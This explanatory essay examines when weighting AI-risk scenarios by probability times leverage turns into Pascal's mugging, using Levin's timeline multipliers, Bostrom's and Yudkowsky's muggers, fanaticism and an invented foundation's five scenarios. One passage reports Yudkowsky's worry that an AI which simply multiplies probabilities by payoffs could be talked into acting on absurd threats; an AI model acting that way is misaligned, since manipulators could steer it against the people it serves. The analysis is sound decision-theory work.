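# When Leverage Weighting of Improbable AI Scenarios Becomes Pascalian

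## Expected value, leverage and Pascal's mugging

Leverage weighting is a method for dividing effort among uncertain futures. People who plan or fund work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as humans losing control of very capable systems, do not know how or when the technology will develop. AI might take over the work of AI research by 2028, or not until the 2040s, and a project that would help a great deal in one scenario may be useless in the other. A planner who uses leverage weighting estimates each scenario's probability and its leverage, which is how much the planner's own effort would change the outcome if that scenario came true. The planner then multiplies the two numbers for each scenario and divides the effort in proportion to the products.

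This is usually sensible, but if somebody claims enough leverage or high enough stakes, the multiplication can favour a scenario that hardly anyone believes in. Philosophers study this fault through the thought experiment of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger with no evidence persuades a careful reasoner to hand over his money by promising an absurdly large reward.

### Expected value

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, by Hájek and Jackson, gives the example of a bet in which you receive $10 if a coin lands heads and pay $1 if it lands tails. Taking the bet is worth (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5, and declining is worth 0, so a person who maximizes expected value takes it. The $4.50 is the average per play over many plays, not the result of any single play, which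 is part of why the rule feels safe for coin tosses and much less safe for a one-time gamble that will almost certainly lose.

Value can be measured in units other than money. A charity might count lives saved, in which case it follows the rule by choosing the option that saves the most lives on average. Decision theorists often use expected utility instead, where utility measures how good an outcome is and may rise more slowly than the money or the lives. If every extra life adds as much utility as the one before, maximizing expected utility and maximizing expected lives saved lead to the same choices. Most of the problems below depend on this assumption.

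### Why a planner weights by leverage

Suppose a fire station has one engine and receives two alarms. The Mill Street alarm is 80% likely to be genuine, but another crew is already close by, so if there is a fire, the engine would raise the chance of saving the house by only 5 percentage points. The Hill Road alarm is 20% likely to be genuine, but no other crew is near, so if there is a fire, the engine would raise the chance by 50 points. Going to Mill Street therefore gives a 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% chance of saving a house that would otherwise burn down, while going to Hill Road gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. The dispatcher should send the engine to Hill Road, even though that call is probably a false alarm.

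The 4% and the 10% are each a chance of making a difference, which is the probability of the scenario times the leverage in it. If one building matters more than the other, say because it is a full hospital, the dispatcher also needs to know the stake, which is the value that depends on the outcome. The expected value of sending the engine is the chance of making a difference times the stake.

A research field can divide its effort among scenarios. Dividing it in proportion to probability times leverage is the right rule only if each doubling of effort on a scenario produces about the same improvement. If returns to effort did not diminish, all effort should go to the scenario with the highest expected return.

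In AI, leverage weighting is usually applied to timelines, which are probability distributions over when AI reaches a stated threshold, such as automating AI research. On the blog Multiplier, Trevor Levin gives two reasons why effort might count for more if the threshold comes early. Fewer people would be working on the problem by then, since world leaders and many others would join in only later. The work would also be easier to aim, because the companies, techniques and politicians involved would probably be the ones we can already see.

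Levin starts from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of when the important decisions about AI will be made: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% afterwards. He multiplies the earliest period by 3, leaves the two middle ones alone and divides the last by 3. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the shares become about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. A two-year master's degree that would make someone 40% more effective per year looks worthwhile on the unweighted figures but not on the weighted ones. Levin concludes that it is better to start work now with less skill, which he compares to turning up at a fire now with a weaker hose. He says that the multipliers may be totally wrong, and he finds the arguments for higher ratios about as good as those for lower ones.

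Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses "leverage" a little more broadly, to mean the expected impact of a strategy given that a particular scenario happens, including how good the future would be if the effort succeeded. Here it is easier to separate leverage, the change in the chance of a good outcome, from the stake, the value of that outcome, because a weak argument can inflate either one.

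### Pascal's wager

Pascal's mugging is named after an argument by Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, that a person should wager on God's existence even if it seems very improbable. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Pascal's Wager* compares the choice to buying a lottery ticket with an infinite prize, which has infinite expected value however poor the odds. Hájek and Jackson use *p* for the probability that God exists. Wagering for God then has an expected value of (*p* × ∞) plus some finite amount, which is infinite for any *p* above zero, while the expected value of not wagering is finite.

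There are respectable grounds for refusing Pascal's wager. Standard versions of expected utility theory exclude infinite utilities. Hájek and Jackson point out that tossing a coin to decide whether to wager also has infinite expected utility, as does wagering only if one particular ticket in a million wins, so the argument cannot single out wagering itself. One can also argue that the infinite rewards offered by rival gods, some of whom reward only atheists, cancel out.

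### The mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives a version of Pascal's wager with finite stakes. A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers "from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below it. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still, but it is finite, and a short computer program could define it.

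The threat works because such a large number has such a short description. Solomonoff induction, one standard way to make Occam's razor precise, halves the prior probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit a program needs to specify it, so 20 extra bits reduce the probability by a factor of about a million. Magic powers from outside our universe take a great many bits to specify, so the stranger's story starts out extremely improbable. But naming a larger number takes only a few more bits, and those bits can multiply the number of victims by far more than they reduce the probability. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction still gives, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

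Yudkowsky's follow-up essay, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), shows where the ordinary defence fails. Suppose the stranger offers to save a googol lives, 10^100. If his story needs more than 332 bits to specify, its probability is below about one in 10^100, and the offer is worth less than one expected life. If he instead offers to save a googolplex lives, 10 to the power of a googol, the story would need something like a googol bits to bring the offer below one expected life. That is far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe, but the stranger told the story in a couple of sentences.

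In 2007, Yudkowsky worried about how an AI would respond to the mugger. A person would dismiss the threat as absurd and keep the five dollars, but an AI built to calculate probabilities and multiply them by payoffs would lack that sense of absurdity, and tiny differences between tiny probabilities would determine everything it did.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) retold the story for philosophers as a dialogue, with smaller numbers and a promise instead of a threat. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to repay Pascal a multiple of the wallet's contents tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal puts the chance of getting a tenfold return at 1 in 1,000. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, Pascal replies that the chance of repayment is now much lower, since the mugger probably does not have that much money. This is a good answer as long as the probability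 falls when the promise rises.

The mugger then claims to have magic powers that let him grant any finite amount of happiness. He asks Pascal for the probability that he has these powers and will keep any promise, however extravagant, and Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 1 in 10^16. The mugger names the reward only after hearing this probability. The 10 livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be an even trade. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which gives Pascal 10^18 × 10^−16 = 100 expected happy days in exchange for one. Pascal has said that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000 and that he is not risk-averse, so he finds no error in the calculation and hands over his wallet. When he mentions his doubts about infinite values, the mugger assures him that his powers are strictly finite.

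The mugging works because Pascal commits to a fixed probability *p* that the mugger will keep his promise, whatever its size, before the mugger names the payoff. However small *p* is, the mugger can then promise more than the cost divided by *p*. The mugging would fail if Pascal's probability shrank at least as fast as the promise grew, and the economist Robin Hanson has suggested a principled reason why it should.

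A natural reply is that the stranger might just as well do the opposite and reward people who refuse him. Hájek and Jackson report a version of this from Hiller and Hansen, in which every mugger has a mirror image who pays you for declining. The expected values cancel only if the two are exactly as likely. With a payoff this large, the slightest imbalance determines which choice has the higher expected value, and the stranger's promise is some small evidence that he will keep it. Bostrom's mugger makes this point himself. The reply may still be right in practice, since nobody can measure such an imbalance, but the problem then becomes the precision of the estimate rather than the size of the probability.

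### Fanaticism

Pascal gives in because his way of valuing gambles commits him to what philosophers now call fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines this as the view that, for any probability above zero and any finite good, there is some greater finite good such that having that probability of getting the greater good is better than getting the lesser one for certain.

Hájek and Jackson compare saving 1,000 lives for certain with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a better outcome. If that outcome is saving a billion lives, the gamble saves 100,000 in expectation. Fanaticism implies that some finite number of lives would make the gamble better than the certain option, even if a billion is too few.

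In Wilkinson's own, harsher case, a donor with $2,000 can either buy bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the very distant future. The research has a tiny chance, perhaps one in 10^100, of one day allowing infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value theory favours the research, but a donor who funds it will almost certainly have let a person die for no benefit.

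Anyone who maximizes expected value without limiting how valuable an outcome can be is committed to fanaticism. Rejecting expected value theory may not be enough to avoid it. Wilkinson argues for fanaticism from weaker premises, and Beckstead and Thomas, as Hájek and Jackson describe their work, argue that the only ways to avoid it are extraordinary caution or circular preferences.

The technical sense of "fanatic" has little to do with the everyday insult, which describes a zealot whom no argument can move. Wilkinson says that his intuition recoils from the positronium verdict, but he accepts it because the alternatives look worse to him. The technical term also doesn't fit everyone who backs a long shot. A funder who takes a 1-in-10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, but who would refuse a 1-in-10^30 chance however large the prize, has rejected fanaticism. The view concerns what happens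 as the probability keeps shrinking, which one bet rarely reveals.

### How the term drifted

People also use "Pascal's mugging" loosely. Yudkowsky complained in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) that they were applying the phrase to the feeling of being mugged that a high-stakes charitable appeal can produce, whether or not the appeal had a low probability of success. He regretted having coined it. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), he had already argued that the size of the payoff is not the flaw in Pascal's wager, and that a large payoff does not make the probability small. For example, a programme with an even chance of stopping a pandemic has enormous stakes but is not a Pascal's mugging.

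He is plainly right about this, but he also wants to keep the term for something much narrower, which is harder to accept. He thinks even Bostrom's dialogue misses the problem because its numbers are too small. He would put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below 1 in 10^18 and keep his wallet. For him, the real difficulty begins with numbers like a googolplex, and it should never arise in a universe with about 10^80 atoms in range of our telescopes. A commenter on XiXiDu's *What do you mean by Pascal's mugging?* (2014) likewise objected to using the phrase for anything of very low probability and very high impact.

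Yudkowsky's requirement that a Pascalian case involve absurd numbers would exclude nearly every case a funder is likely to meet. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a 10^−20 chance of a good of size 10^40, which has the same expected value as a certain good of size 10^20. Hardly anyone would treat the two as equal when making a decision, yet neither number is extreme enough to meet his requirement. A more useful definition for a planner keeps his condition of low probability and drops the need for absurd numbers. A case is then Pascalian if it rests on a tiny chance of making a difference, and its expected value is high only because of the size of the stake or a leverage claim with little evidence behind it.

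"Tiny" still needs to be defined. According to the same post, people routinely insure against or act to prevent one-in-a-million risks, and nobody calls this Pascal's mugging.

The dispatcher who sends the engine to Hill Road and the Pascal who gives up his wallet both multiply a probability by what is at stake. She has a 20% chance of a real fire and knows where the other crews are. He has one chance in 10 quadrillion and only a stranger's word for it. Levin's figures are much closer to hers, with a 15% share for the early years and a multiplier of three. But the same calculation could be done with a share of one in a thousand and a multiplier of several thousand, or with far more extreme figures, so it doesn't settle at what point sensible leverage weighting becomes Pascal's mugging.

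## How probability times leverage can favour almost any scenario

Levin's own example, a student's choice about a master's degree, shows how much can depend on a single multiplier.

### A master's degree in public policy

In Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, Levin imagines someone who can either study public policy from January 2027 to December 2028 or go straight into an entry-level policy job. The degree would make them 40% more effective from graduation until the end of 2036. After that, it would make no difference, because the rest of their career would count for more.

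If a student treats AI timelines as a single deadline at the end of 2033, starting work now leaves seven years. Taking the degree leaves five years, each worth 1.4 years without it, so the two options tie. Levin, following the philosopher Toby Ord, objects to the single date because a plan should allow for the whole range of possible dates. He also thinks the student should forecast when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which may be years before or after the technology reaches a given threshold. He takes Greenblatt's forecast to be about a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research by September 2028, yet Greenblatt places only 15% of the importance of these decisions before 2029.

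We can treat the shares of decision importance as points. Someone who starts work now collects 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points by the end of 2036. Someone who takes the degree misses the 15 points before 2029 but collects 1.4 times the other 45, which is 63. The 40 points after 2036 are the same either way, so the degree comes out slightly ahead.

Levin's multipliers change the shares to about 44, 24, 19 and 13. Starting work now is then worth about 87 points and taking the degree about 61, so starting work now becomes the better choice.

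The choice depends on the multiplier for the years before 2029, and the multiplier of 1/3 for the years after 2036 has no effect on it. The degree gains 18 points in the later years (40% of 45) and loses 15 points times the early multiplier, so it comes out behind once that multiplier passes 1.2. Levin's multiplier of 3, which he adapted from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question, could be twice too high and the advice would still stand.

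But the student's choice depends only on the early share, in percent, times the early multiplier, and the degree is the worse option whenever that product is above 18. In Levin's version, the product is 15 × 3 = 45. A share of 1% with a multiplier of 20 would also be enough, as would a share of 0.01% with a multiplier of 2,000. In the last case, the student would give up the degree for a period that has a one in 10,000 chance of mattering.

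Anyone who copies the method should also check that the two inputs measure different things. Decision importance is supposed to measure how much a period's decisions matter, and leverage how much one person's work can affect them. If the early years received a high share of importance partly because a few people could have a lot of influence then, adding a leverage multiplier for the same reason would count that influence twice.

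### The break-even rule

How large does a multiplier have to be before one scenario outweighs all the others together? Let the scenario have probability *p* and leverage *L*, and let *M* be the average leverage in the other scenarios, weighted by their probabilities. The scenario's product is *p* × *L*, and the others add up to (1 − *p*) × *M*. The scenario therefore outweighs the rest when

*L* / *M* > (1 − *p*) / *p*.

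The right-hand side is the odds against the scenario. A scenario with a 25% probability needs more than 3 times the leverage of the others, one with a 1% probability needs more than 99 times, and one with a one-in-a-million probability needs about a million times. If the scenario's leverage exceeds this threshold, a planner who divides effort in proportion to the products will give it more than half of the effort.

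Levin's early period falls a little short of half the total weight. At a probability of 15%, it would need about 5.7 times the average leverage of the other three periods to reach half. Levin gives it a multiplier of 3, which is about 4.4 times their average of about 0.69, so it gets 44%. A multiplier of 3.9 would have given it more than half.

The condition is easier to meet for a planner who puts everything into the best scenario, because an improbable scenario then has to beat only the strongest alternative. If that alternative has a probability of 25%, a 1% scenario needs more than 25 times its leverage. To outweigh all the other scenarios combined, it would need more than 99 times their average leverage.

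Weighting scenarios by probability times leverage is sound in itself. If a scenario really does offer 99 times the leverage of the others, a 1% chance of it deserves as much attention as everything else combined. But an advocate can write down a multiplier of 99 as easily as a multiplier of 3. Probabilities must add up to 100%, so an advocate who raises one has to lower others and defend that too. Multipliers have no fixed total, so an advocate can raise one without changing the rest.

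### Five invented scenarios

The numbers in the following example are made up, and later sections will use them again. Suppose that a small foundation has one grant to make. In a typical scenario, the grant would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, and this is its baseline leverage. The foundation considers five scenarios:

- **A, early.** AI systems take over AI research within a few years. The probability is 25%, and the grant has 3 times its baseline leverage because few other people would have time to help.
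- **B, middle.** They do so during the following decade. The probability is 50%, and the leverage is the baseline.
- **C, late.** They do so later still. The probability is about 25%, and the leverage is a third of the baseline.
- **D, the obscure design.** One small laboratory builds a catastrophic system by an unusual method. The probability is 1 in 10,000, but the applicants say their technique would lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if it happened.
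- **E, the vast future.** A theory that almost no physicist accepts turns out to be true, and it would let a surviving civilization support a billion times as many people. The probability is 1 in 10^12, and the applicants say their project would be certain to save that civilization.

The table shows the expected value of the grant in each scenario. The last column uses a stake of one million for scenarios A to D to make the numbers easy to compare.

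| Scenario | Probability | Leverage | Chance of making a difference | Stake relative to A | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, early | 25% | 3 in 100,000 | 7.5 in a million | 1 | 7.5 |
| B, middle | 50% | 1 in 100,000 | 5 in a million | 1 | 5 |
| C, late | about 25% | 1 in 300,000 | 0.83 in a million | 1 | 0.83 |
| D, obscure design | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 10 in a million | 1 | 10 |
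| E, vast future | 1 in 10^12 | 1 | 1 in 10^12 | 1 billion | 1,000 |

Without the two long shots, the foundation would put about 56% of its effort into the early scenario, 38% into the middle one and 6% into the late one. This favours short timelines more than probability alone would, but it is hardly alarming.

The obscure design changes this because its expected value of 10 exceeds the early scenario's 7.5, although the early scenario is 2,500 times as probable. A foundation that backs only the best option would give the applicants the whole grant, and one that divides the grant in proportion to expected value would give them 43%. The ranking is sensitive to the estimated risk reduction. If the technique would lower the risk by 7 percentage points rather than 10, the early scenario would rank first, and if it would lower the risk by only 1 point, the obscure design would also rank below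 the middle scenario.

The vast future has a value of 1,000, which is 100 times that of the obscure design and more than 40 times that of the other four scenarios combined. A division in proportion to value would give the vast future about 98% of the effort, even though the grant has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of making any difference there.

The two long shots win for different reasons. On the applicants' figures, the chance of making a difference is slightly higher in the obscure design than in the early scenario, and the case for it depends entirely on whether the 10 points are real. In the vast future, the chance is minute even if every claim about the project is true, and only the size of the stake makes up for it.

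### The limit on leverage

Leverage is a change in a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, which would mean turning certain disaster into certain success. In practice, the limit is usually lower, because a project cannot remove more risk than there is. If a scenario would end in catastrophe only 20% of the time, the leverage in it cannot exceed 0.2.

The chance of making a difference therefore cannot exceed the probability of the scenario. When the stakes are equal, a scenario cannot be the best choice if it is less probable than the best rival's chance of making a difference, however impressive the project.

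The early scenario gives the foundation a probability threshold of 7.5 in a million, or about 1 in 133,000. If the stakes are equal, no scenario less probable than that can beat the early scenario. The obscure design has a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is above the threshold, so the foundation has to examine the leverage claim. A scenario with a probability of one in a million is below the threshold, so the foundation can rule it out as the best option without reading the project plan.

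This also qualifies the break-even rule. A one-in-a-million scenario needs about a million times the leverage of the others to outweigh them, but the foundation's baseline is 1 in 100,000, so no multiplier can exceed 100,000. A planner who works only with relative multipliers, as Levin does, can easily miss this limit. Converting a multiplier back into an absolute change in risk shows whether it is possible.

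The limit protects large actors more than small ones. If a government could lower the risk by 1 percentage point in a typical scenario and by 3 in the early one, its bar would be 0.75%, and it could set aside any equal-stake scenario less likely than about 1 in 133. A private donor whose baseline was one in a billion would have a bar of about 1 in 1.3 billion, which rules out very little. The donor should still be suspicious of a proposal that claims a 10-percentage-point reduction in the obscure design, because a gift that does 10,000 times less than the foundation's grant in the early scenario will probably do far less in that design too.

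A scenario below the bar can win only with a larger stake. The vast future has a probability of 1 in 10^12, so with an equal stake its expected value could never exceed one millionth in the table's units. To overtake the early scenario, it needs a stake at least 7.5 million times as large, and the applicants claim a billion. If the foundation had put the probability at 1 in 10^20, the applicants could have claimed a stake of 10^17, because stakes, unlike leverage, have no upper limit unless the planner's scale of value sets one.

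Arguments like this can work without magic powers or other universes. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour's mugger uses research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential to get the wallet. The promised reward is the enormous future that humanity might have. Many serious people already think such a future is possible, so the victim cannot dismiss the story as easily as one about the Seventh Dimension. The foundation's vast future is an exaggerated case of the same kind. In either case, a planner would learn little by debating the project's leverage, because the argument would still succeed with leverage far below 1.

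### A multiplier for every scenario

Levin's multipliers rank the years before 2029 first, but an advocate of any other period could choose multipliers that rank that period first. The table starts from the same decision-importance shares of 15, 25, 20 and 40% and changes only the multipliers. The first row uses Levin's multipliers, and the other three use invented ones.

| Period favoured | Multipliers, in order | Resulting shares |
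|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 3, 1, 1, 1/3 | 44, 24, 19, 13% |
| 2029–2032 | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 12, 40, 16, 32% |
| 2033–2036 | 1, 1, 3, 1 | 11, 18, 43, 29% |
| After 2036 | 1/3, 1, 1, 3 | 3, 15, 12, 71% |

All of these multipliers fall within the range from Levin's 1/3 to his 3. A funder who heard from only one of the four advocates would probably find that advocate's numbers moderate.

Each advocate could also give respectable reasons. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* gives arguments on both sides. One argument for favouring short timelines, in addition to Levin's two, is that someone who prepares for a short timeline can switch to a longer one later. Long timelines may offer more leverage because many people in the field are still junior and will gain influence, and because some work, such as building a movement or negotiating an international agreement, has stages that nobody can rush.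 People who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to them also have a reason to plan for a later administration.

Two of these arguments start from the overall risk of catastrophe and reach opposite conclusions. Someone who thinks the risk is low may expect most of it to come from unusually short timelines, and so should concentrate on those. Someone who thinks the risk is very high may expect humanity to survive only if AI takes a long time to arrive, and so should prepare for long timelines, where success is still possible. Delaney calls the second approach "playing to your outs", a phrase from card games. A planner therefore cannot choose between these arguments without first deciding how high the risk is, which is one of the most disputed questions in the field.

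Delaney finds the case for shorter timelines a bit stronger and suggests focusing on roughly the 30th percentile of one's own distribution, but admits that this is very simplistic. This tilt is mild and would be hard to call Pascalian.

The best multiplier also depends on the planner's goals and resources. Forethought concludes that work to prevent AI takeover probably has the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated in 2 to 10 years, with direct work better suited to the shorter end of that range and funding to the longer end. For work to improve the future after humanity avoids takeover, it favours timelines of more than 10 years. One organization could therefore legitimately use several sets of multipliers, and a multiplier borrowed from a researcher may be wrong for a funder.

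Planners also sort scenarios by the difficulty of alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. If alignment is easy, companies will probably manage it without much outside help, and if it is nearly impossible, extra research will probably not be enough. Alignment researchers seem to have the most leverage when the difficulty is somewhere in between, so they have a reason to concentrate on that scenario even if they think it less likely than not.

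Suppose a researcher gives probabilities of 40% to easy, 35% to the middle case and 25% to nearly impossible. A multiplier of 5 for the middle case raises its share to about 73%. A campaigner for an international pause in AI development could accept the same probabilities but apply the 5 to the nearly impossible case, arguing that only a pause would help there and that hardly anyone is working on one. That would raise the nearly impossible case's share to about 63%. Both may be right about their own work, but neither result shows where the whole field should put its effort.

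Small multipliers limit this problem. If no scenario can be assigned more than 3 times the leverage of the others, a scenario with a probability below 25% cannot outweigh the rest combined. Allowing multipliers of 100 or 10,000 lets improbable scenarios compete. A reader of Delaney's post suggested a practical check: roughly rating concrete projects as high, medium or low under each timeline. A project that rates well under every timeline can be justified without a contested multiplier.

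### Many gods and many scenarios

Critics of Pascal's wager have long made a similar complaint, known as the many-gods objection. Diderot remarked in the eighteenth century that an imam could reason in just the same way. If the same argument supports believing in each of several incompatible gods, it gives no reason to choose one over another.

A defender of the wager can reply that picking some god and hoping is still better than picking none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* describes this "ecumenical" response and two answers to it. One is that the rival source of infinite reward might not be a god but a machine that gives supreme pleasure to everyone, whatever they believe. The other is that one of the possible gods might punish the people who wager for him and reward those who do not.

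The people who proposed the obscure design could give the foundation the same reply. They might concede that there are thousands of other improbable designs but argue that the foundation should still fund some long shot. But funding a long shot could also do harm. For example, publishing a defence against an obscure design might draw a careless laboratory's attention to that design. If this is about as likely as the defence working, and about as consequential, the two possibilities cancel out.

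Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, set out in full the reply that mirror-image muggers cancel out the mugger's offer. They argue that the trick works by drawing Pascal's attention to one remote reward for handing over his wallet, so that he overlooks the equally remote rewards for keeping it.

Under their rule, a person may disregard a newly mentioned possibility only when there is a matching possibility on the other side that nobody had mentioned. The rule does not cover the small chance that one car journey makes climate change worse, because driving makes harm more likely than benefit. Nor does it cover the tiny chance that the mugger will knock Pascal out at some particular instant, because stepping back makes the blow less likely at every instant and there is no matching danger in moving away.

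A slight imbalance could still tip the calculation. Hiller and Hasan accept that some possibilities may objectively be more likely than others, but argue that Pascal has no basis for saying which. This is more convincing when he has no information than when he has a little. They also recognize that the reply may not cover every case. In a note on Balfour's argument, they say that it works only if the tiny risks to future people have matching possibilities on the other side. They believe that at least some do, but leave the reasons for another occasion.

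For the foundation, the test separates the scenarios quite well. The early scenario has evidence in its favour, because researchers have published forecasts of when AI will automate AI research and can defend them. A planner who invented a mirror image, in which preparing for early automation makes catastrophe more likely by the same amount, would need to explain how. The vast future has no comparable evidence. The foundation can just as easily imagine that the same physical theory is true and that the project destroys the civilization it was meant to save, and nobody has evidence about which is more likely. The result for the obscure design depends on what the applicants have done. If they have tested their technique on a working example of the design, their scenario is better supported than its mirror image. If they have only the estimate of 10 percentage points, the two scenarios are equally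 unsupported.

The limit on leverage stops a single one-in-a-million scenario from outweighing the foundation's early scenario, but many such scenarios together can still outweigh it. Suppose twenty applicants each describe a different one-in-a-million scenario with an equal stake, and each claims certain success. Each scenario has an expected value of 1 in the table's units, so together they have 20, while the early, middle and late scenarios add up to about 13.3. A foundation that divides its effort in proportion to expected value would give the twenty applicants 60% of it, although the chance that any of their scenarios comes true is only 1 in 50,000.

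A planner can easily create this problem without any applicants by writing down twenty unlikely scenarios in an afternoon. The division of effort then depends on how many the planner happened to write. The remedy is to ask what supports each leverage figure before including it in the sum. A claim of certain success in a one-in-a-million scenario will rarely have good support. Such a claim may be well supported in a more ordinary scenario, and then the planner should accept the resulting division of effort even if it looks lopsided.

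## Estimating the chance that the work makes a difference

The invented foundation could rank its five scenarios because the example included the chance that work on each one would make a difference. Real arguments about AI risk usually omit that number. People instead quote the risk of catastrophe or the probability of the scenario that worries them, and both are normally much larger.

### Three probabilities

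The baseline risk is the chance that the catastrophe happens if the planner does nothing. People confuse it with the probability of the scenario, which also includes futures that end well, and with the chance that the work makes a difference.

Suppose the foundation's early scenario, which has a 25% probability, has a 20% baseline risk of catastrophe. The grant's chance of making a difference in that scenario is still 7.5 in a million, so the baseline risk is more than 25,000 times as large.

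A project cannot remove more risk than there is, so the grant's chance of making a difference in the early scenario is at most 25% × 20%, or 5%. A high baseline risk raises this maximum, but the actual chance could still be far smaller, such as one in 20 billion.

### The coin at the end of time

The philosopher Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, thinks that a high probability of an AI catastrophe, which people in the field call "p(doom)", does not rule out that working on AI safety is a Pascal's mugging. Thornley also disagrees with people who say that it is one.

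In one thought experiment, God will flip a coin at the end of time. Everyone goes to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a bajillion (some enormous number), but he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. When you object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be, because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50%.

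That answer shouldn't persuade anyone. The 50% is the baseline risk, and handing over the wallet changes it only if the stranger has the power he claims. Even if he does, the coin would land heads half the time anyway, so the chance of making a difference is half of one in a bajillion. Multiplied by 10 bajillion people, that is five people saved in expectation. This seems worth a wallet, but it is the same trick that Bostrom's mugger played on Pascal.

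To defend AI safety against the charge that it is Pascalian, one has to argue that the chance of averting a catastrophe is high enough, and Thornley believes it is. He says that the situation is still undecided and that his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from the presidents and company heads who will make the big decisions. This shows that readers could influence those decisions, but not how likely they are to succeed. If each person has a 1-in-10 chance of persuading the next, the chance of success over four steps is 1 in 10,000. If each has a 1-in-100 chance, it is 1 in 100 million, and the last person's decision still has to matter. Thornley claims only that the chance is far above one in a bajillion, which is a low standard.

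Readers of the post objected that informed critics had never confused the two numbers. One said that the people they knew who would not donate to AI safety already thought their chance of influencing the outcome was too low. Thornley replied that he wanted people to argue about that chance. Another reader noted that a small chance of preventing a catastrophe usually comes with a small chance of causing one, and that most people in the field think some respected projects have made things worse. Thornley agreed that the calculation should include the chance of causing harm. If a project has a 7-in-a-million chance of averting the catastrophe and a 6-in-a-million chance of causing it, the planner should multiply the stake by the difference, one in a million.

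### Nearly hopeless cases

A very high baseline risk can even be a reason to expect less from a project. Yudkowsky made this argument in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organization he co-founded. In it, Amber has invested in a company building drones to buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. Coral, a computer security expert, thinks the company's head, Mr. Topaz, will never make the drones secure. Amber pleads that raising the chance of success from 0% to 10% would still be very valuable.

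Coral answers that effort tends to multiply the odds of success rather than add percentage points. She puts the odds against Mr. Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1 and supposes that tactful advice could make them five times better, or 200,000 to 1, which would raise his chance of success by about 4 in a million. If the same advice went to a project with a 15% chance, the odds against it would start at 17 to 3 and become 17 to 15, raising its chance to 47%. That gain of 32 percentage points is roughly 80,000 times as large as Mr. Topaz's.

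The chance of success, *p*, follows an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of the odds. A small improvement in the log odds raises *p* in proportion to *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 1% or 99%. The same improvement therefore raises *p* about 25 times as much when the odds are even as when success is very unlikely or nearly certain. This arithmetic underlies the view that alignment researchers have the most leverage when the problem is neither easy nor nearly impossible.

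The logistic curve is an assumption about how effort affects the chance of success, and a single discovery might not follow it. A 50% risk also doesn't prove that extra work would make much difference. Someone might arrive at 50% by thinking the problem is equally likely to be trivial or hopeless, and extra work would hardly matter in either case. The planner has to examine each scenario to find out whether extra work would help.

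### Governments, crowds and single donors

Some people cite a high p(doom) to argue about what a society or the US government should do, and a commenter on Thornley's post said this is the typical use. Governments could clearly do a great deal about a large risk if they tried, so for them a high baseline risk does suggest a high chance of making a difference. Thornley agreed, but said he had mostly met the argument as a reply to individuals who worried that the case for a career in AI safety was a Pascal's mugging. For an individual, the step from "the risk is high" to "you can lower it" is far too doubtful to leave unstated. In the foundation's early scenario, the government's chance of making a difference was a thousand times the grant's.

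Another commenter argued that tiny contributions are not Pascalian if they add up. Suppose that a bajillion people each have a wallet to give, and that each wallet supplies a bajillionth of what it takes to get everyone into heaven. One wallet is very unlikely to make the difference, but all of them together would certainly bring an enormous gain at a fairly modest cost. If each person refused because the chance was too small, they would all end up in hell.

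This reply is right when the chance is small because each contribution is a small share of an effort that could work, but not when it is small because the effort probably can't work at all. If a bajillion people gave their wallets to Thornley's stranger, the chance of success would still be about one in a bajillion, since every wallet depends on the same doubtful claim about his powers. A planner can write the chance of making a difference as the chance that the route can work times the contributor's share in making it work. More contributors can raise their combined share towards 1, but they can't change the chance that the route can work.

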